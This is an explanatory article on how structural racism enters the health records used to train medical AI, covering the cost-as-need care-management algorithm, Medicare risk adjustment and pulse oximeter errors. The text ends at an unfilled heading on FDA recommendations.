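# How structural racism and social determinants enter the data that train health care AI

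## How health records become training data, and where racism enters them

Health care AI is software that learns patterns from past patients' data to predict something about new patients, such as who has undiagnosed diabetes or who will be back in hospital within a month. Most of the data comes from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files in which clinics and hospitals keep a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments, bills and notes. Clinicians and office staff write those records to treat people and get paid for it. When developers later reuse the records to train AI, the data reflect whatever shaped the original care, such as who could get an appointment and whose symptoms a doctor followed up, and race has affected both in the United States, where most of the research comes from.

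Here, a model is a mathematical rule fitted to data. The developer supplies *features*, which are the information about each patient that the rule may use, such as age and blood pressure. The developer also supplies a *label*, which is the recorded outcome to predict, such as a diabetes diagnosis. A computer then adjusts the rule until its predictions come close to the labels across many patients.

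Some newer models have no single label. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe a model from Epic, an American maker of EHR software, that turns each chart into a sequence of short codes for recorded events and learns to predict the next code. It draws on a dataset of 191 million patients and 11 billion encounters with the health system. In such a model, a diagnosis is a label when the model predicts it and a feature when the model predicts later codes, so a recording error affects training in both roles.

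### Structural racism and social determinants

Structural racism means the ways in which institutions, laws and resources together produce unequal conditions by race, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers define it in different ways. Dean and Thorpe (2022), in *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It*, start from a 2011 paper by Gil Gee and Chandra Ford, which describes large systems and ideologies that interact to produce inequities without requiring anyone's intent. They end with a later definition, from Zinzi Bailey, Mary Bassett and colleagues, that stresses how systems such as housing, credit, policing and medicine reinforce one another. Dean and Thorpe reserve "structural" for that interaction and call racism inside one type of institution "institutional", though many social scientists use the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters a good deal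 to someone measuring racism across counties but less to someone reading a medical record, where a single entry ("did not attend") can reflect both a bus timetable and a job without sick leave.

Structural racism differs from individual prejudice, though the two often occur together. A doctor who takes a patient's symptoms less seriously because she is Black is acting on prejudice, but an insurance system can leave her without a regular doctor even if nobody in it is prejudiced. Either can leave the same gap in her record, and nobody can tell from the gap which one caused it.

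*Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* treats race and ethnicity as social constructs, noting that humans share 99.9% of their genome and that race does not explain the remaining variation. This is a reason to explain racial differences in health by structural racism rather than by the older idea that Black people are sicker by nature. Race is still worth recording because it can be essential for understanding exposure to harm and past exclusion from care, as Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. They consider it a mistake to treat a social category as a stable biological variable without justification.

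*Synthetic Data and Health Equity* (Gallon, 2024) traces the argument over biology back to 1850, when the Black physician James McCune Smith argued that poor living conditions, not innate difference, explained the rates of disease among enslaved people. In *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois used data to connect earlier sickness and death among the city's Black residents with unemployment, poor housing and inadequate food. Researchers now use the term "social determinants of health" for living conditions that affect health, such as income, housing, transport, schooling and insurance. Despite this early work, white-dominated medicine mostly kept looking for racial predispositions. A federal task force took up the social explanation only in 1985, in what became known as the Heckler Report. The task force also found that national health data on Hispanic, Asian American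 and American Indian and Alaska Native people was limited or did not exist.

Social determinants affect everybody, and structural racism helps determine which ones each person faces. Some researchers count structural racism as a social determinant itself, and *Study designs, measures and indexes used in studying the structural racism* does so. The two overlap heavily, but far from completely. A poor White patient without a car misses appointments too, and a well-off Black patient may still meet a doctor who doubts her.

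A health record can be accurate even when it reflects unequal conditions. Dean and Thorpe describe an index of structural racism in US counties on which higher scores were associated with higher body mass index among Black adults and lower body mass index among White adults. If a clinic measures one of those Black adults correctly, the number in the chart is accurate, however unjust the conditions behind it. Perets, Stagno and colleagues applied this distinction in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, their review of empirical studies of bias in records. They included 116 studies and excluded 45 that showed a difference between groups of patients without showing bias. Records that are less accurate for some groups than for others are a harder problem for a model.

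### One visit, from the front desk to the dataset

A hypothetical patient, a 52-year-old Black woman, has felt tired and thirsty for months. She has type 2 diabetes but does not know it.

If she cannot leave her shift or has no insurance, she may never visit the clinic, and no record would be made. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. Suppose she does visit once, but otherwise relies on a free clinic whose records are not connected to this clinic's.

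At the front desk, a clerk enters a patient's address, insurer and race. The standard practice is to ask patients their race, but staff may instead enter what they perceive, as *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* acknowledges of its own data from a children's emergency department. People also design the list of options on the screen, and none may fit a particular patient. In Epic's dataset, race is unspecified for 25.8 million people, more than one in eight, and the published counts use only the first race listed for each person.

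A small conceptual literature covers the effects of this kind of design. Rozier, Patel and Cross (2022), in *Electronic Health Records as Biased Tools or Tools Against Bias*, argue that the design and later use of an EHR can entrench systemic racism or help people challenge it. For instance, a clerk could fill in a race field by guessing, or a hospital could use the same field to count which patients never got a test. An article summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Racism and electronic health records (EHRs)* (2023) describes the problem as individual, organizational and structural at once. These are frameworks more than findings, useful for knowing where to look but without estimates of how much any one EHR screen distorts the data.

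A nurse then takes measurements. Body weight is fairly safe from racial bias, but blood oxygen is less so because the usual device, a fingertip pulse oximeter, makes larger errors on darker skin.

If the doctor puts the patient's tiredness down to stress and doesn't order a blood sugar test, her record will contain no result, and a developer who later counts every untested patient as healthy will label her as free of diabetes. Researchers call this pattern disparate censorship when one group goes untested more often. Earlier entries in a patient's chart may also be associated with how much testing she gets. Some hospitals add behavioral flags, which warn that a patient may be aggressive or disruptive. In one large urban health system, *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* found that flags were rare overall but more common on Black emergency patients' charts than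 on White patients'. Flagged patients also completed less basic testing, but this is an association, and a flagged patient may have left early. In the children's emergency department, Black youths received the high-aggression flag more often than White youths even when staff had documented similar answers to the screening questions, although the study could not rule out other clinical reasons.

After a visit, the doctor picks a diagnosis code and writes a free-text clinical note, and the billing office sends a claim. The note's wording can cast doubt on patients or blame them, which researchers call stigmatizing language. *Differences in Health Professionals’ Engagement With Electronic Health Records* found that staff at two institutions viewed and modified the records of minoritized inpatients less than those of White inpatients. This could well make the data on minoritized inpatients less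 complete, though the study inferred that effect and did not measure it.

Finally, the developer decides whose records are good enough to use. For the model that preceded Curiosity, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, kept only adults with at least two successive face-to-face encounters within two years. The rule is a sensible way to exclude people who get their main care elsewhere and so have incomplete charts, but it also excludes the woman with one visit. Together with the removal of children and some other filters, it left 118 million of more than 300 million patients. Waxler and colleagues note that the US population in the full database largely matches the census, but this does not show that the patients they kept resemble those they excluded.

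A developer with a looser rule would keep her. Her row might look like this:

| Column | Value stored | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Unspecified | Black |
| Body mass index | 31 | 31 |
| Doctor visits this year | 1 | 4, three of them at the free clinic |
| Blood sugar test | blank | high, had anyone measured it |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 |

### The distortions in symbols

Y* is a patient's true condition or need, and Y is the recorded label. X* is the true value of some measurement, and X is the recorded feature. S is 1 for a person in the data and 0 for a person who is not.

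A *wrong label* is a Y that differs from Y*, like the 0 in the last row of the table. If such slips fell evenly on everyone they would mostly blur a model's predictions. Label bias arises when the gap differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write this as an inequality, with G for the group a person belongs to:

P(Y = Y* | G = g) ≠ P(Y = Y* | G ≠ g)

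The inequality means that labels match the truth more often in one group than outside it. The direction of the errors also needs checking. If 5% of one group's labels are false alarms and 5% of another's are missed cases, the labels are equally accurate in both groups and the inequality does not hold, but a model trained on them would overestimate illness in the first group and underestimate it in the second.

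Developers often know that Y is only a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Li and colleagues distinguish proxies for the wrong thing, such as a care-management algorithm's use of spending to represent medical need, from labels that measure the right thing but measure it less well in some groups. The first problem calls for predicting a different outcome, and the second for a better instrument or wider testing.

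A *wrong feature* is a recorded value X that differs from the true value X*. The two are related by X = X* + e, where e is the measurement error, which becomes a problem when its average differs between groups. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give an example in *Measurement and Fairness*. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. Averaging over a million profiles would not remove this difference, because more data cancels only errors that center on zero.

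Health records also have *missing values*. Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. People with high blood sugar and obvious symptoms get tested, but people with high blood sugar and no regular doctor often do not, so the results on file give a skewed picture of what testing everyone would show.

A *missing person* has S = 0. The developer can learn how Y relates to X only among people with S = 1, but the model will also serve others. Selection bias is the distortion that results when the people in the data differ from the people the model serves. Our patient's absence from Waxler and colleagues' dataset would be an example if people like her have more undiagnosed illness than regular patients of the same age and weight.

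### Why accuracy can hide the problem

Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two equally large groups have diabetes, and that doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B. The recorded rates are then 9% and 6%. In general, if doctors diagnose a share d of the true cases in a group and never diagnose a healthy person,

P(Y = 1 | X, G) = d × P(Y* = 1 | X, G)

with a different d for each group. A flawless model of Y reports 9% and 6%. Every check against the recorded labels comes out perfect, and the model still takes group B to be healthier than group A, which is false.

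The usual check is calibration. A model is calibrated within a group if about 10% of the members it assigns a 10% risk turn out to have the condition, and so on for other risk levels. Calibration against Y does not show that the model is calibrated against Y*.

The same pattern appears in real data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national US health survey from 2011 to 2018, with a sample of about 18,000 adults. Participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and the whole survey population was given blood tests, whether or not a doctor had ordered one. The researchers trained a model to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They then compared its estimates with a fuller label that counted people as diabetic if either a blood test or a diagnosis indicated it. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for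 Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Unequal access to doctors probably explains part of this, but the comparison doesn't measure how much.

That model was wrong even though it had the race field, and deleting the field would not fix it. If no other feature differed between the two groups in the example, a model without the field would predict 7.5% for everyone. This would close the gap between the groups but leave both below the true 10%. In practice, features such as address and insurer do differ by race, so a model can use them to partly reproduce the 9% and 6%.

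Deleting the race field can also do harm. Using the fuller label, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared models with and without race. They set 1.5% as the risk above which a patient can expect to benefit from diabetes screening. The race-blind model gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the screening threshold, but Asian patients with that score had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. Overall, the model would have left nearly 14% of Asian patients without a screening likely to benefit them and sent about 9% of White patients for an unnecessary one. The race-aware model avoided these systematic errors. Including race therefore helps when the label is good, but it makes the model reproduce the undercount more exactly when the label is bad. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also warn that a formula that includes race may encourage people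 to believe in inborn differences, a harm that accuracy figures don't measure.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which a model trained on a proxy predicts the true outcome better with fewer features. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), one such case is leaving out a feature that rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome when the other features are held fixed. The worked example is arrests as a proxy for crime, where heavy policing of a neighborhood raises arrests without necessarily raising crime. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which developers usually lack. Li and colleagues likewise note that nobody can establish label bias from the dataset alone, because it is a relation between the labels and something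 outside them. They also found, in simulations and on real data, that collecting more of the same biased labels can make the bias worse.

Epic's newest model, Curiosity, is a fair test of how much scale changes this. It scored between 0.82 and 0.94 at predicting documented deaths, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that records can miss deaths outside the health system, such as those at home, unless someone reports them, and that the data does not show whether a patient with no recorded death is still alive. They give results by age for several pediatric tasks and leave performance across other patient subgroups to further validation.

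## A care-management algorithm that treated spending as medical need

The best-documented case of a distorted label in health care comes from software that American hospitals and insurers use to pick patients for care management. These programs give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments, to reduce emergency room visits. The help is expensive, so health systems buy a risk score and offer places to the patients who score highest. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

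Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools. They had the algorithm's input data, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health records, so they could work out where the bias came from. Researchers outside a company can usually see only a commercial algorithm's output. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict spending, and less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

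### What the score predicted

The study used records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were covered by risk-based contracts, in which a hospital shares the financial risk of its patients' care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. Everyone had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over.

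The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims. Its features included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider the program.

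This way of allocating places assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the program. A health system wants to know how much each patient would benefit, which is a harder question about cause and effect. Obermeyer and colleagues take the assumption as given and test whether the score identifies the neediest patients.

### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. A count of conditions depends partly on what doctors diagnose and record, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse results on measures of diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anemia and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based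 on earlier clinical studies, the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% higher death rate, and the blood sugar difference implies a 30% higher death rate.

For spending, the score was nearly even-handed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With R for the score, C for next year's cost and H for the number of active chronic conditions, the two results are:

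E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

So the score was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health, which can happen when the same illness leads to less spending in one group than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then each receive $8,000 of care. Even a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score, although the Black patient has one more condition.

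To estimate how this affected who was selected for the program, the researchers simulated a fairer cutoff. They replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm might not reach 46.5%, although people often quote the figure as if it would. The simulation used patients' race and the illnesses they actually had that year, which aren't available to a model that predicts from the previous year's claims without race.

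### Why equally sick patients cost less

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, so comparing simple averages would not have revealed the problem. But Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap shrinks to $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions, so roughly a third of the $1,801 gap reflects which illnesses patients had.

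The two groups also received different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They appear to have received care late, although the spending figures alone cannot show why.

Poorer access to care is one likely reason. Black patients are more likely to be poor, so distance, transport, work and child care more often keep them from appointments, even when they have insurance.

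Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in this sample, because every patient was insured. The quality of coverage might explain some of it, since two insured people can face very different bills for the same specialist visit, but the study does not test this. Uninsured people generate no insurance claims, so a score built from claims also leaves them out.

The third possible explanation is clinicians' behavior, for which Obermeyer and colleagues cite other research. In a trial in Oakland, California, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients who saw a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care. Because patients did not choose their providers, something about the encounter, possibly communication, trust or bias, affected how much care they received. Psychologists have found that physicians perceive Black patients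 differently, for instance in intelligence and pain tolerance. Some studies also trace Black patients' lower trust in medicine to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

Nobody has divided the $1,801 among these causes. For the algorithm the division matters little, because any of them lowers spending without lowering need.

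### Training on a different label

To test whether changing the label would help, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. All three excluded race and differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

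| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar by the usual standards of accuracy. Each does best on the outcome it was trained to predict and reasonably well on the others. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Someone choosing among these labels for convenience would have seen little in the accuracy figures to suggest that the choice affected the group's racial makeup.

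The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure of bias, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

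This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since little else had changed. It is weaker as an estimate of what patients would gain. The measure counts illnesses and the new label partly predicts health, so some improvement was to be expected. The figure also comes from an experiment on stored data, which did not measure how many more Black patients later received a nurse or an appointment.

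### The defense that the tool only predicted cost

One defense of the algorithm is that its developer built it to predict cost, and it did so accurately for both groups. On this view, any unfairness lies in the health system that produced the costs, or in the hospitals that used the score for the wrong purpose.

The algorithm's score works well for an insurer that needs to predict its members' costs to plan next year's budget. Predicting cost was also normal practice. A Society of Actuaries evaluation measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. The algorithm could harm Black patients without anyone involved intending it, which makes this a clear example of structural racism.

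The defense fails because the tool's stated goal, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, was to predict complex health needs so that a program could manage them. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) noted that many developers still claimed to predict "health risks" or "health needs" when their products predicted costs, and argued that they should not be allowed to. A hospital that buys a product described this way has little reason to suspect that the score predicts costs.

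Total cost is a poor choice of label even for a hospital that cares only about money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that lead to very expensive care, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A program meant to save money should therefore look for avoidable costs. In the experiment, the top group chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the group chosen by the avoidable-cost model. Switching from total to avoidable costs would also have raised the Black share of the group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even the group chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the total-cost model's group.

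Doctors might have corrected for the score's bias, since for most of the patients it flagged, it only prompted them to consider enrollment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the program. If the hospital had drawn patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the same enrollment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have given 26.9%, and choosing by predicted health alone would have given 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which seems generous given how close 19.2% is to the random result. The simulations leave out administrative and human factors that also affect enrollment, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

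### One hospital and two groups

The original data came from a single academic hospital, where patients and spending may differ from those elsewhere. The developer's replication largely addresses this concern for people with commercial insurance, but it does not cover patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, who may face different barriers.

The main analysis also compares only Black and White patients. It counts everyone who identified as Black as Black, regardless of any other identities they recorded, so it cannot show how race combines with ethnicity. In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer argued that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. The mechanism makes this likely, but researchers would have to measure the size of the effect for each group. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives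 for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, describes the evidence as deepest on anti-Black bias and identifies gaps for other groups.

Another limit is that the measure of health counts only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the real gap is larger than 4.8 to 3.8, and replacing cost with diagnosed illness as the label would not correct the undercount.

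### Looking for distorted labels in advance

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with health because they had unusually rich records. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a method for warning developers of bias before they train a full model.

AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each patient's data into a shorter form and then tries to reconstruct the original. The model's errors shrink as it trains on more patients. AEquity fits a curve to this improvement to estimate how many patients the model needs to learn a group well. It reports this number as a base-2 logarithm, so an increase of 1 means twice as many patients. The developer calculates the value separately for, say, Black and White patients labeled "high risk". If the values differ a lot, the label may apply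 to different kinds of people in the two groups.

Gulamali and colleagues tried the method on the three labels from the 2019 study with a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. For patients at high risk of high total costs, the two groups' values differed by 0.47, which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. The difference was also significant for avoidable costs, but for active chronic conditions it was not distinguishable from zero. Gulamali and colleagues thus arrived at the same label that Obermeyer and colleagues had favored, using about 3% of the available data. The original patient records are private, but Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic copy. The AEquity study used only public data, so it presumably tested the method on that copy.

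This result is useful, but it comes from a case whose answer was already known. AEquity compares how learnable two groups are, which doesn't establish whether a label is true. The same paper applies it to deaths in a national health survey, where the difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so the method recommended the five-year label. That recommendation may well lead to a model that performs more evenly, but both labels record real deaths, and the method doesn't identify a mistake in the one-year label. Two groups can also differ on this measure because their illnesses differ. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias and that developers still need to identify gold-standard labels. It can suggest which of several labels to examine more closely, provided that someone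 has already recorded a good one.

### Spending as the basis for Medicare payments

In some settings, spending is the right thing to predict, but it still carries the effects of unequal care. Through a program called Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member. To discourage plans from avoiding sick people, it pays more for members with higher predicted costs, a practice called risk adjustment. The formula that predicts these costs is based on past spending for each diagnosis in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly.

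In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) approximated the formula using data on 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare. The table compares each group's actual costs with the formula's predictions. The last column shows how much the researchers would add per person if members of each group used care as similar White beneficiaries did.

| Group | Average spending | Predicted minus actual | Added payment |
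|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | $604 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | $518 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | $513 |
| Non-Hispanic White | $8,557 | −$129 | no target |

The Medicare formula predicts more spending for Black beneficiaries than they actually have, while the care-management score in the 2019 study matched Black patients' spending closely. A likely reason is that the two models use different features. The care-management algorithm had detailed past costs, procedures and medications, from which it could learn that certain patients receive less care. The Medicare formula uses little beyond age, sex, diagnoses and county, so it predicts something close to the average cost for people with the same diagnoses, most of whom are White, and reproduces less of the distortion in the spending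 label.

Reitsma and colleagues attribute these groups' low spending to likely barriers to access, and argue that plans may need still larger payments to close the gap. The positive figures therefore do not mean that these groups receive too much care. American Indian and Alaska Native beneficiaries had the highest average spending of any group, and the formula underpredicted it, so one comparison cannot represent every group.

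The researchers tested two ways of reaching their targets. One adds a flat amount to the payment for each person in the four minoritized groups and subtracts an amount for each White person to keep the total the same. The other, constrained regression, changes how much the formula pays for each medical condition until the average payment for each group meets its target. It pays more for conditions that are more common in the minoritized groups, regardless of who has them, so the formula does not need to include race. Constrained regression also generally predicted more spending than the flat adjustment did for people in counties with worse social and economic conditions. Neither method reduced accuracy much. The baseline formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the alternatives explained 12.6% or 12.7%.

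The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to pay fairly for people with several chronic illnesses, so the idea is practical. But the money goes to an insurance plan, and the study does not model whether plans would spend it on better care for the members it was paid for. The study also relied on diagnosed conditions and partly imputed race codes. If some groups are underdiagnosed, the true disparities are probably larger than the estimates.

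### Whether the market has changed

The 2019 study quickly drew attention, and Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the heads of major insurance companies about it. Obermeyer said the letters had a great impact, but testified in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. Obermeyer urged public programs such as Medicare and Medicaid to pay only for tools whose makers state exactly what the tools predict, and to check those predictions on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. Buyers could run these checks without seeing a company's code. Obermeyer has an interest in such checks, disclosed in the testimony, as co-founder of a company that offers them as a free, philanthropically funded service.

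Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy research organization KFF about how far the industry has come since the study. Federal requirements are narrowing, so Runquist offers the health system leaders who buy these tools an equity checklist to use before a purchase and sample contract clauses for dealing with vendors.

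## Models of severe illness: misread oxygen levels and tests never ordered

Many hospitals use models that warn staff when a patient is about to become severely ill. Some predict deterioration in general, and others predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Unlike the care-management algorithm, which predicted spending, these models predict illness. Their features are mostly vital signs and laboratory results, but one standard feature, the blood oxygen level, comes from a device that makes larger errors on darker skin. Their labels also often depend on whether a doctor later ordered a test.

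### How a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Measuring this directly requires drawing blood from an artery. The oximeter instead shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) through the skin, as Tobin and Jubran (2022) explain in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*. Hemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light and less of the red than hemoglobin without oxygen.

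Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device uses the heartbeat to pick out the arteries. Each beat pushes extra blood into the finger, and a little less light gets through. For each wavelength, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then compares the two results:

R = (AC red / DC red) ÷ (AC infrared / DC infrared)

A higher R means less oxygen. The device turns R into a percentage with a calibration curve, which the manufacturer makes by comparing R with oxygen levels measured in volunteers' arterial blood. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the curve fits light skin best.

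Melanin, the pigment in skin, does not pulse, so in theory the division cancels it out, but some of its effect remains. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, suggests that pigmentation probably changes the relationship between the light that gets through and the oxygen level. Poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish can also distort a reading.

### Low oxygen that the device misses

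Tobin and Jubran reported in 1990 that oximeters were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients on ventilators. The problem became widely known only in 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes of them. They looked for dangerously low oxygen levels despite reassuring readings, which *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* calls occult hypoxemia. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of White patients' measurements. In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

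Later studies mostly found gaps in the same direction, but smaller ones. Among 1,061 hospitalized children, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of Black patients' measurements and 5.8% of White patients'. The problem also affects Asian and American Indian patients. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* cites a study by Henry and colleagues that estimated rates of 6.6% for both of these groups, 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

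Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading wouldn't work well, because the errors for Black and White patients differ in spread as well as in average. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarizes a study of about 151,000 patients by Burnett and colleagues, in which the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. Subtracting 0.8 from Black patients' readings would line up the averages but leave the wider scatter. Checking the device once against a blood sample is also not enough to trust its later readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that, in veterans' hospitals, a close match between an earlier pair of readings was a weaker sign that later pairs would match for Black patients than for White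 patients.

These errors can affect treatment because hospitals use cutoffs. *The Silent Saboteur* gives the example of a Black patient whose doctor sends her home with a reading of 92% when her true level is low enough for admission. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sudat and colleagues linked misreadings to racial differences in admission and treatment (cited in Plaisime 2023, *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*). Other researchers have linked them to delays in Covid-19 treatment and in giving oxygen. But the review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* judged the evidence on clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions. Patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse than others, but few studies track every step from a wrong reading to a worse outcome.

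### How the error reaches scores and models

Suppose a hypothetical warning score adds three points for an oxygen saturation of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. A patient whose true level is 91% but whose oximeter shows 94% scores two points too low and may not trigger an alert. A trained model doesn't use an explicit rule like this, but if it has learned that 94% is fairly safe, it will make much the same mistake.

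Oximeter errors can also get into training labels. Sleep clinics grade the severity of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting the breathing events that come with a drop in oxygen. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, compared this method with direct measurements of airflow and found that it picked up about 20% fewer of the airflow events in Black participants than in White participants. A model trained on these severity grades would learn to underrate the condition in Black patients, even if it never received an oximeter reading.

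*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the oximeter's error carries into models. The researchers selected 844 Black and 844 White patients from US intensive care records, matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to predict each patient's recorded race from four vital signs. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a model correctly tells which is which when given one Black and one White patient. Random guessing gives 0.5, and their main model reached 0.74, with oximeter readings contributing most. A model using oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate had an AUC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with saturation measured in arterial blood. Blood pressure showed no such difference when measured by arm cuff or by a line in the artery,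 so the oximeter itself seems to add racial information.

This experiment shows that vital signs carry information about race, as addresses and insurers do. It tested predictions of race, not illness, so it doesn't show how many sepsis alerts the error delays. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) warn in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* that a model may amplify the oximeter's inaccuracies instead of detecting them. That is plausible, since nothing in the readings marks which ones are wrong.

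### The FDA's draft recommendations

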